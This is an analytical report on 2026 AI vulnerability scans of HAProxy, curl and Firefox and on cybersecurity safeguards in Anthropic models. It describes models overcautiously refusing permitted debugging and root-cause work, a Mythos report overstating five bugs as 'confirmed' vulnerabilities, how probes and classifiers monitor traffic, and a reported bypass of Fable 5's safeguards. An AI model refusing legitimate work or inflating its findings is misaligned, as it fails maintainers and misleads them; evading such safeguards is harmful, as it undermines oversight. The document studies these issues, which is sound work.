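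The kernel developers reply that an excluded fault is still a bug. Linux kernel documentation asks people to report such faults wherever the kernel could do better, and the security team accepts private reports of borderline cases. This answers the objection reasonably well as long as agents report the faults they classify as ordinary bugs. HAProxy's record also supports the reply. In July 2026 its developers documented that a malicious web page could misuse the administration mode of HAProxy's statistics page through a logged-in administrator's browser. HAProxy's *Changes since version 3.5-dev2* (2026) lists both this note and a new check on where administration commands come from.

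Two other projects make their exclusions easier to challenge. Traefik is also a proxy, and its *Security Decisions* pairs each kind of report that the maintainers reject with the closest variant that they do treat as a vulnerability. It links to published advisories as proof, and nearly every area it covers has produced both rejected reports and CVEs. An agent could learn more from such a pair than from an exclusion alone, because it can compare its finding with both. The *Threat Model* (2026) for Apache APISIX, a program that manages traffic to other software, tags every claim to show whether it comes from public documents, a maintainer's confirmation or inference. The maintainers had confirmed or removed the last of the inferences by the 30 May revision.

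Labeling a fault as an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability can still harm users, because some install only updates that carry a security warning. HAProxy's developers ask people to install every maintenance release. They listed 144 known bugs in version 3.4.2 when the branch had reached 3.4.4, only two releases later, and warned that anyone who stayed on an older version risked outages and possible security problems.

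## Spring and summer 2026: the Mythos reports on HAProxy

In 2026 HAProxy's maintainers received between 60 and 100 findings from Anthropic's Mythos model. A threat model was little help with them because they came without a reproducer, a patch or even the version of the code they described. Yet a colleague of Tarreau's had already run Mythos on HAProxy and sent in work that Tarreau admired.

### Project Glasswing

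Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. According to the launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

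Anthropic also worried about how well the model could write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Its researchers asked two models to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, according to figures reprinted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps without any restrictions, and wanted the owners of important software to fix it first. It also lacked safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous output, and planned to test new ones on a less risky Opus model.

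Project Glasswing was the scheme for giving defenders this head start. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could scan open-source code as well as their own. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations.

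Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model. It also donated $4 million in cash to help maintainers cope with the new reports. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits were worth up to 25 times the donations, though partners could spend some of the credits on writing patches.

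Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, wrote that the project would give open-source maintainers these tools free of charge, on top of their share of the donations. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) also expected the model to supply workable patches with its findings, leaving maintainers more time for their own code. He reported that Kroah-Hartman, at first a sceptic, now thought some AI-written patches were "pretty good". Maintainers who wanted access could apply through a separate programme called Claude for Open Source.

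Stenberg called the launch an amazingly successful marketing stunt. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but thought the caution was justified this time. He looked up the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

### The colleague's report

Tarreau had no access to Mythos, but a trusted colleague used it to analyse HAProxy. The colleague checked the findings and wrote patches before passing them on. Tarreau wrote that the depth and complexity of a few of the bugs impressed him, and he wondered whether anyone would ever have found them without such tools.

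He did not say how many bugs there were or identify any of them, so nobody outside the project can judge how deep the bugs were, even from HAProxy's public records. On 8 May 2026 Tarreau announced a development version, 3.4-dev11, with 50 bug fixes. He wrote that some were for old bugs found in AI-assisted reviews, which he considered good news because nobody would have to fix them later (HAProxy, 2026). The next announcement, five days later, lists 19 more fixes, two thirds of which came from code reviews and were of low importance (HAProxy, 2026). Neither announcement names a model.

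The colleague had done most of the triage. Anyone writing a patch has to work out which condition fails and how the program gets there, and in doing so usually discovers if the reported bug cannot happen. HAProxy's maintainers still had to review and backport the patches, but they could start from a known fault and a proposed fix.

### Two batches of 30 to 50 entries

The team later obtained two batches of Mythos findings about HAProxy, each with 30 to 50 entries. Tarreau learned from this that other people had been running the model on his code without telling him. He did not say who they were, but he said that obtaining the reports took extraordinary effort. He gave no date, but this was probably around early summer, because the team worked on the reports with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic listed among its latest public models on 2 June.

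Tarreau called the reports "painfully unusable by developers". They were written in very long single-line paragraphs, with no code excerpts, clear explanations, reproducers or fixes.

The reports did not give a commit ID, so the developers had to find out by trial and error which version Mythos had examined. HAProxy's code changes quickly. The 8 May version contained 100 new commits, and developers added another 62 in the next five days. A line number can therefore be wrong within a week, and a developer who cannot find the fault may be looking at code that somebody has already fixed.

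The team gave the reports to Opus 4.8 and asked it to decode them and propose fixes. Tarreau thought this worked reasonably well, but Opus could not reconstruct everything that Mythos had observed. While a model works, its context holds the files it has opened, the function calls it has followed, the guesses it has dropped and the output of any tests. The report only summarizes this context, and whoever made the batches passed on nothing else.

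Opus could read the same source code, but it had to guess which path through the code Mythos had followed. For example, an entry might state that a buffer overflows when a client closes a stream early, but omit the configuration setting and unusual packet order that Mythos had found were needed to trigger it. Opus might then find a check that normally prevents the overflow and wrongly reject the finding. It might also accept a false finding and write a careful patch for a bug that can never occur. A reproducer would have settled most such cases.

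Opus was also the weaker model. Anthropic has acknowledged that its public models can't find the most sophisticated vulnerabilities. If those models also have trouble recognising such vulnerabilities from a poor description, some of the best entries may have been among those Opus failed to confirm.

The team merged about a third of the proposed fixes, after reworking them to suit HAProxy's standards and long-term plans. The two batches together held 60 to 100 entries. If Opus proposed one fix for each entry, about 20 to 33 fixes went into HAProxy, or 10 to 17 if it proposed fixes for only half of the entries.

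Some of the other two thirds may have been duplicates or real faults too small to be worth fixing, rather than false positives, and the developers could not always tell whether a fix did anything. Tarreau did not say how many of the merged fixes closed a vulnerability.

Even the higher figure is a small share of that year's fixes. Version 3.3.5 came out on 9 March, and by 21 October the developers had merged 580 later fixes into its branch, according to HAProxy's (2026) list of known bugs. Twenty to 33 fixes would be about 3 to 6 per cent of that total, if they all applied to the branch. The list does not record who or what found each bug.

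### What curl and Firefox received

curl's maintainers also got a Mythos report from somebody else's scan. Alpha-Omega had offered Stenberg access to the model, and he signed the contract, but weeks passed and the access never came. He then accepted an offer from somebody who already had the model to run the scan for him. He didn't mind much, since he had little time to experiment with prompts. The blogger Anderegg (2026), in *on curl and mythos*, found it "wild" that such an important project had to go through a third party.

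The report arrived on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of code. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team confirmed one, which it rated low severity. The team judged three others to be false positives, because they described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation, and classed the last as an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found these very nicely explained, with barely any false positives.

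He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, since he saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. He added that he could only speak for one program. Thomas Karpiniec (2026), a programmer, argued instead in *Mythos and Legends* that researchers had already gone through curl piece by piece with weaker models, so Mythos had little left to find. He invited readers to laugh at him if many new vulnerabilities turned up within months.

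Stenberg had expected curl to pass 30 published vulnerabilities by the middle of 2026, and by November the project had confirmed 81 for the year. Some could be in code written after the scan, but the scan must have missed many that were already there.

How somebody used the model may explain this better than the model's ability does. Sethi, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, pointed out that nobody knew how familiar the person running the scan was with curl, and bet that Stenberg would have got very different results. According to the report, which Stenberg published in July, several copies of the model read files in parallel and looked for variants of curl's past vulnerabilities, and the main session then checked each candidate by reading the source again. This was one scan, and nobody from curl could tell the model where to look further.

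Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had direct access to Mythos Preview and benefited far more from it. Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs that the model had found, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla's April releases fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025.

Its engineers had started with Opus 4.6 and built a system around the tools they already used for fuzzing. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how it works:

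1. The system starts many temporary virtual machines and gives each one a file to search.
2. The prompt tells the model, in essence, that this part of the code contains a bug and that it should find the bug and build a test case.
3. The model runs its test and drops guesses that it cannot reproduce.
4. Mozilla's engineers remove duplicates, judge the severity of what remains, and write and review the fixes.

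One of the resulting tests is a tiny web page that adds more than 65,535 rows to a table. The row count then no longer fits in the space Firefox reserves for it, a bug that years of fuzzing had missed. Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, had produced too many false positives to be practical.

Anthropic reported that Mozilla found over ten times as many bugs with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. Some of that gain came from the work of Mozilla's engineers, who say that both the models and their own techniques got much better over the same months.

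| Scan | Who ran it | What reached the maintainers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAProxy, colleague's scan | A colleague with access | Checked findings with patches | A few deep bugs, number unpublished |
| HAProxy, two batches | Unnamed | 60 to 100 entries without reproducers, fixes or commit ID | About a third of Opus's proposed fixes merged |
| curl, May 2026 | Unnamed | Five claimed vulnerabilities and about 20 well-explained bugs | One low-severity vulnerability |
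| Firefox 150 | Mozilla's engineers | Findings with test cases | 271 security bugs fixed |

Firefox's count of 271 and curl's count of one are based on different criteria. Mozilla rates a bug high when a testing tool reports certain kinds of memory misuse, generally without checking whether an attacker could exploit it. curl's team asks what each flaw would let an attacker do. Firefox is also a much larger program, and over 100 people contributed code to the effort, whereas HAProxy's core team is very small.

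HAProxy and curl are closer in size, and their results look surprisingly similar. Mythos described about 20 ordinary bugs in curl, or roughly 11 per 100,000 lines. If HAProxy merged 20 to 33 fixes, that is 7 to 12 per 100,000 lines. The comparison is rough because it sets bugs reported in one scan of curl against fixes merged from two batches of HAProxy reports. But it suggests that the HAProxy batches contained about as much useful material as the curl report, and that the developers had to work much harder to find it.

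Other recipients were enthusiastic. According to Karpiniec, wolfSSL's makers published eight CVEs after scanning their cryptography library and wrote that Mythos lived up to the hype on their code. One flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'.

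### The model, the prompt or the hand-over

Mythos is the least likely cause of the trouble at HAProxy. It had found bugs in HAProxy that impressed Tarreau, explained curl's bugs clearly and built working tests for Firefox. But some of his complaints apply to AI models in general. Stenberg also objects to the length of their reports, and the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl show that Mythos could overstate severity.

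The prompt probably explains more. Mozilla asked for a test case with every bug and got one. Tarreau wrote that Mythos did not communicate efficiently "since it wasn't asked to". If the prompt asked only for a list of vulnerabilities, that would explain the missing reproducers.

The prompt can't explain the missing commit ID, though. Whoever ran the scans had HAProxy's source code and could have looked up its version in seconds. They could also have kept the sessions and asked the same model the developers' questions, with its context intact. The main fault therefore seems to be the hand-over, with the prompt a close second. The prompts are not public, so Mythos may have produced reproducers that somebody left out.

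Tarreau blamed Anthropic and wrote that the reports made him doubt whether the company knows how developers work. But he never said that Anthropic made the batches, and its own disclosure process is supposed to prevent reports like these. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces a finding and reassesses its severity, then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

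By then, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 per cent of these to be real and 62.4 per cent to be high or critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in Anthropic's data and objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold them, since most of the flaws had no fix yet.

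"Real" is also defined broadly. Anthropic (2026) explains on its disclosure dashboard that the category includes bugs that somebody has already reported and bugs that maintainers will not fix because they fall outside the threat model. The shortcomings that curl's team rejected might well count as real under this definition. Maintainers would probably give a lower figure than the outside firms do.

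Many reports also skip the outside firms. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities by 22 May, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. It had sent 1,129 of them (71 per cent) straight to maintainers without further assessment, and said the maintainers had asked for this. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087, including 3,225 (63 per cent) sent directly. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that these direct reports "may contain false positives".

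That appears to conflict with the company's policy. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human security researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding the company reports. Anthropic also promises to include a candidate patch when its tools produce one, and to try to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project large numbers of findings.

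Even an unchecked finding from Anthropic should contain more than HAProxy received. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields in the company's record of each finding, including the commit, the location in the code, the steps to reproduce the bug and a fingerprint of the file that demonstrates it. A field can be empty if the information is unknown. If the HAProxy batches came from these records, somebody probably removed useful information before the developers saw them. In November 2026, a newer Anthropic service sent curl a separate file for each finding, with a reproducer and in many cases a patch (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

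It seems more likely that one of the organisations in Project Glasswing scanned HAProxy for its own purposes. The dashboard's published CVE records and advisories don't include HAProxy, although they leave out findings that are still confidential. Anthropic's policy covers only vulnerabilities that Anthropic discovers, so it did not require a partner that scanned somebody else's code to have a person check the findings or to agree on a pace with the maintainers. In June Anthropic said it was working on advice for writing reports that open-source maintainers could triage and act on more easily.

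## June to November 2026: safeguards that refuse security work

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has different safeguards. When a request touches certain subjects, including cybersecurity, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic tuned the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Tarreau thought the release might solve HAProxy's trouble with second-hand reports until he tried the model on low-level code.

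### How the safeguards work

In February 2026, Anthropic began using detectors that monitor a model's internal activity for signs of misuse and acknowledged that they would cause friction for legitimate security researchers, according to Fortune (2026).

The version on Opus 5 has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. A language model turns whatever it reads into lists of numbers, and a small detector called a probe checks those numbers in all traffic for patterns that suggest hacking. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a classifier, a second language model that Anthropic trained on examples of forbidden exchanges, and the two results together determine whether the conversation continues. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agentic tasks in the training examples because they allow abuse on a large scale, but a maintainer's bug hunt is also a long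 agentic task.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A developer who asks a harmless question can therefore trigger a block if the model has just opened a security report. Opus 4.8 then takes over by default, and the user sees a notice of the switch. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 unless the user changes it back.

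Anthropic sorts security work into four categories. "Dual use" means that the same work can serve an attacker or a defender.

| Category | Examples | Does Fable 5 help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Malware, ransomware, denial of service | No |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other public models would struggle to find | No |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Often, but the classifiers block a large fraction |
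| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known vulnerabilities | Yes, apart from false positives |

Some of the false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of letting a dangerous one through. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

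On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the safeguards would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

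Opus 5, which followed on 24 July, relaxed the safeguards to let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block penetration testing, exploit writing and the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source are mostly defenders, while attackers often have only the finished program. That distinction makes sense for commercial software but works less well for HAProxy, because attackers can download its source too.

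Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September under the same policy, but with a wider safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 calls the wider margin temporary and says the company is working to reduce false positives. Six days later, Anthropic extended the limits to a cheaper model, Sonnet 5.5. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* that it was the first Sonnet model to ship with them.

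### Refusals on HAProxy's code

Tarreau found Fable 5 useless for low-level development. He saw no realistic way to use it to scan code for security problems, or even to read a security report, because it immediately refused and prompted him to switch to Opus 4.8. As far as he could tell, the word "bug" in a prompt was enough to cause a refusal when the model was also reading C code. The word alone probably isn't the trigger, since the probe measures the model's internal numbers, but a request to find bugs in internet-facing C code could easily resemble the start of an attack.

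Anthropic's advice supports his account. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company tells people who use the model for routine security tasks to "expect high fallback rates".

The advice also covers Fable 5.1, which Tarreau does not mention. Anthropic released it between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and its safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities. When Tarreau published his verdict on Fable 5 in November, it may therefore not have applied to the newer version.

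He liked Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 far more. He compared them to a skilful coworker and could give them long, complex tasks without worrying about the result. They found bugs and occasionally produced a working reproducer. The safeguards interrupted him much less often than on Fable 5, but still too often for him to rely on the models when he needed to verify that code was secure. Later in the essay he wrote that the safeguards stop maintainers at the first step, scanning their own code, which fits his experience with Fable 5 but not his description of the two Opus models.

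Tarreau's oddest complaint is that the Opus models often refused to study the root cause of bugs that already had a reproducer. By then the hard part of the search is over, and the developer wants to know why the program fails. Anthropic classes debugging and the repair of known vulnerabilities as benign, and it advertises the models' skill at this work. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a bug in a popular open-source package manager, where Opus 5 found the root cause and fixed a case that the community's patch had missed. The refusals Tarreau describes therefore look like false positives under Anthropic's own rules.

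The refusals are more likely to come from the classifiers than from the model. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison. It also refused malicious requests least often, so Anthropic has good reason to want safeguards beyond the model's own refusals.

Each refusal used up Tarreau's time and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure usage. Some tasks took three or four attempts. At other times he accepted Opus 4.8 and had to "wait for ages" while it worked out a reproducer. He did not say how many refusals he got or how many hours he lost.

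Anthropic does not charge for a security request that the safeguards block before the model produces any output. If the block comes midway, the customer pays for what the model has read and written so far, and separately for the weaker model's answer. This could be expensive for someone who pays by the token and loses a session after the model has read thousands of lines of C. Tarreau had a flat subscription from the Linux Foundation and only once used as much as a tenth of his weekly allowance, so the waiting probably bothered him more than the lost tokens.

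The switch to a weaker model may also leave some bugs unfound. Anthropic tested its models, with all safeguards off, on about 830 entry points into open-source programs, asking them to find a vulnerability and start building an exploit. Opus 5 caused at least a memory-safety crash on 79.4 per cent of the targets, almost the same share as Mythos 5, while Opus 4.8 did so on 38.5 per cent.

### How often the safeguards block harmless work

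Anthropic's published figures mostly compare one model with another:

- At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.
- Anthropic expected those on Opus 5 to intervene about 85 per cent less often than those on Fable 5.
- Users of Claude Code could expect about 60 per cent fewer security interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

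None of these figures is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. The 5 per cent figure covers all users and also counts blocks for biology and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Most people never ask Claude about memory errors in C, so the average would change little even if maintainers were blocked in half their sessions. The figure also predates July's stricter classifier.

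The other two figures suggest that Fable 5.1 still intervenes well over twice as often as Opus 5, since Fable 5.1 keeps 40 per cent of Fable 5's interventions and Opus 5 keeps 15 per cent. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have measured the two reductions on different traffic. If Fable 5 stopped nearly every security session that Tarreau tried, an 85 per cent cut would still leave Opus 5 stopping about one in seven, which would fit his description of it quite well.

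To test harmless work directly, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, and Anthropic expected Opus 5 to feel much like earlier Opus models. It did not feel that way to Tarreau, who sometimes had to switch to Opus 4.8 to finish a task. However, he discusses Opus 5 and 5.5 together, so the wider margin on the newer model may explain much of his frustration.

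Anthropic charges for early refusals in three areas other than cybersecurity, including biology. It says it does this because its false-positive rates are lowest there. Its safeguards must therefore be more likely to block harmless security requests than harmless requests in those three areas.

### Why most blocks can hit legitimate users

Even an accurate safeguard will mostly stop innocent people if attackers are rare. In an invented example, suppose 10 out of 10,000 bug-hunting sessions are hostile, and the safeguards stop 95 per cent of the hostile sessions and 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

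- Hostile sessions stopped: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless sessions stopped: 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5
- Harmless share of all stops: 499.5 ÷ (499.5 + 9.5) = about 98 per cent

Cutting the false-positive rate by 85 per cent, from 5 to 0.75 per cent, would reduce the number of harmless sessions stopped to about 75. Legitimate users would still account for 89 per cent of all stops. Their share would fall to half only if the safeguards stopped about one harmless session in 1,000. If 100 of the 10,000 sessions were hostile, legitimate users would account for 84 per cent of stops at the original error rates.

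Long sessions are more likely to be wrongly interrupted, because the safeguards check them repeatedly. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping the work, a session with 50 independent checks would have a 39 per cent chance of an interruption. Real checks are not independent, since they look at much of the same material, but a developer who works with an agent all day could still be far more likely to be interrupted than somebody who asks one question.

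A safeguard may still be a good idea even if most of the users it stops are innocent. If each wrongful stop wasted half an hour, the 500 in the example would waste about 250 hours of work, and a single serious break-in can easily take up more than that. The safeguard's value depends on whether the people behind the nine or ten hostile sessions would have done real damage with the model, and whether they could do the same damage without it.

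### The first steps of an attack

To fix a bug properly, a maintainer has to find it, prove that outside input can reach it and work out why the program fails. Someone who wants to exploit the bug starts the same way. ExploitBench, a test of attack skills that Anthropic uses, divides the route to a full exploit into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash up to running the attacker's own code.

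Turning a web browser crash into a break-in takes a lot of difficult work, so a classifier could in principle let a maintainer produce the crash and block the work that follows. With HAProxy, however, the crash is often the whole attack, because it takes websites offline. A reproducer for any of the three flaws announced in November could therefore also be used for denial of service, which is on Anthropic's list of prohibited uses.

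This may explain why a reproducer seemed to make the refusals worse. A session that contains a working crash program and a request to explain the crash looks much the same whether the user plans to repair HAProxy or attack it, and a classifier that reads only the conversation has little evidence about who is asking. Anthropic accepts this point for high-risk work, and says it will keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. Its Cyber Verification Program is one attempt to do this.

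### Refusals without the extra safeguards

Removing the classifiers does not remove every refusal. In May 2026 Cloudflare described several months of testing AI models on its own systems, including running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. The version Cloudflare received through Project Glasswing lacked the additional safeguards of public models but still refused to do some legitimate research.

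The refusals were inconsistent. In one case, the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed to do so in the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit. The same request could also get different answers on different runs, because a language model's output is partly random.

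These refusals came from the model's training, so a maintainer with access to Mythos might still encounter some of them. Even so, Cloudflare got a lot of work done with the model and particularly valued the findings that came with a working reproducer.

Cloudflare argued that a model whose own refusals are so erratic cannot serve as a complete safety barrier, and that any equally capable model on public sale must have additional safeguards. The argument deserves some weight because Cloudflare had experienced the refusals itself. But it already had the less restricted model, so safeguards on public models would hinder it less than they hindered Tarreau.

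### Do the safeguards hinder defenders more than attackers?

The case for strict safeguards is strongest on exploits. In ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits across all its attempts, Opus 5 produced 99, and Mythos 5 produced 132. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also ran an early version of Opus 5 against simulated company networks. The model completed one attack from start to finish in eight of ten attempts, and the institute judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. The simulations had no human defenders, so real networks could be harder to attack. Still, anyone can buy access to Opus 5, so it is easy to see why Anthropic would not want to offer that ability to every customer.

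Anthropic also has an argument for blocking requests that are probably harmless. People keep finding ways to trick classifiers, and if the classifiers block more than the dangerous requests, a small trick is more likely to unlock something harmless than something dangerous. Anthropic gained a commercial reason as well in June, when every user lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks after one reported bypass. That was worse for legitimate developers than a few extra refusals.

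But the same episode is some of the best evidence for Tarreau's side. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic described the work as routine defence. The classifier it added in July therefore blocked something attackers could easily do with other models, and it interrupted developers' ordinary debugging more often.

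Anthropic holds that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, and it has since changed its rules to let Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 users search source code for them. Much of Tarreau's complaint is thus about how accurately the classifiers apply a policy that already permits most of his work. Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity still showed a tradeoff between accuracy and safety, as Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more of the harmless ones.

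The limits on writing exploits seem justified, but those that block debugging and repair probably hinder defenders more than attackers. An attacker refused by one model loses very little if many others can do the same task, while a maintainer with hundreds of other reports waiting loses an afternoon. Reproducers for crashes are the difficult case, because for a program like HAProxy no rule about the content of a request can allow the test without also allowing the attack.

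Another answer from Anthropic is to give defenders the model's results without access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. This could work well if the results are complete, but HAProxy's developers had already received Mythos's results without the model and could not ask it which version of the code it had read.

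## Who gets the strongest models, and the open-weight alternative

Anthropic also lets some outsiders use its models directly with looser safeguards, after verifying their identity. Its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) is for people whose security work the safeguards keep blocking. In July 2026 Anthropic described it as a free programme for the Opus and Sonnet models, with the same access for every member. Cycode, a security company that joined, said membership allowed high-risk dual-use work but nothing on the prohibited list.

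Tarreau joined the CVP hoping to get access to Mythos. The Linux Foundation had given him six months of Claude Max, Anthropic's subscription for heavy users, and he completed the CVP's checks. He was approved but did not get access to Mythos, even after asking his contacts at Anthropic, who apparently considered the request legitimate. This fits Anthropic's statement of 21 August that the CVP covered Opus and Sonnet, with access to Mythos-class models "to follow".

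He noticed no meaningful difference between the CVP-approved account and his work account, which had no security access, even though the programme's main benefit was supposed to be fewer refusals. This is only an impression, since he gave no counts and may have used the two accounts for different tasks.

### The three tiers of October 2026

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), each tier includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic later added Mythos 5.2. The tiers differ in how much the safeguards let through. Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the conditions.

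| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
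| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic lists open-source maintainers among the people Defense Access is for. An individual has to show a government photo ID, possibly take a live selfie, and describe their security work. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse. No tier permits denial-of-service attacks, so tests that crash HAProxy remain a difficult case.

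Under these rules a maintainer can use Mythos. A Max subscriber can use up to half the weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable, far more than Tarreau usually needed. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan have to buy credits. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Yet Tarreau wrote on 19 November, six weeks after the change, that the CVP still gave no access to Mythos. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's pages. Anthropic promised to move existing members to a suitable tier without a new application, while Tarreau complained that every change to the process meant starting again. He may have been describing his approval before October, or Anthropic may have failed to transfer an account that came through the Linux Foundation. He wrote that in his own testing Defense Access seemed identical to what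 he already had on his personal account, but he did not say whether Mythos was on the list of models.

He also wrote that Anthropic's own graph of scores for the tiers shows Defense Access performing "extremely poorly at discovering bugs". How much this matters depends on what the test required. Exploit development belongs to the tier above, so if the test gave full marks only for a working exploit, Defense Access would score badly even if it found every bug.

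Lacking access to Mythos may also hurt a maintainer less than Tarreau assumes. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5, which anyone can buy, nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, and SecurityWeek reported that it fell well behind only at turning them into exploits. A maintainer who mainly wants to find and fix bugs would probably gain more from an Opus that stopped refusing than from a Mythos with the same safeguards.

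Anthropic has not been very clear about how much a maintainer needs the CVP. In its October announcement, it said that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". On its help page that month, it told users that they could use the same models without approval to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, patch known problems and triage alerts. These statements can both be true, because most professional security work is not code review, but Tarreau had been doing the kind of work the help page described as allowed and still got refusals. Anthropic also warns that the safeguards may block approved members' permitted work while the company refines them.

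### Free subscriptions and OpenAI's Daybreak

Maintainers can get ordinary subscriptions more easily than special access. Anthropic offers six months of Claude Max to maintainers of popular open-source projects, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Open Source Maintainer Subsidy As Developer Acquisition* (2026), a news digest. Tarreau also had a six-month subscription, which was due to run out in December, and he did not intend to pay for another.

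OpenAI has a similar offer, *Codex for Open Source*, which gives selected maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro, including the coding agent Codex, and credits for running models from their own software. They may also get Codex Security, a code-checking tool, but OpenAI decides this case by case because of what its model can do, as The Decoder's *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro and Codex* reported. The application asks for signs of importance such as GitHub stars and monthly downloads. These would undercount the users of a program like HAProxy, which most people install through their Linux distribution, but applicants can also explain why their project matters.

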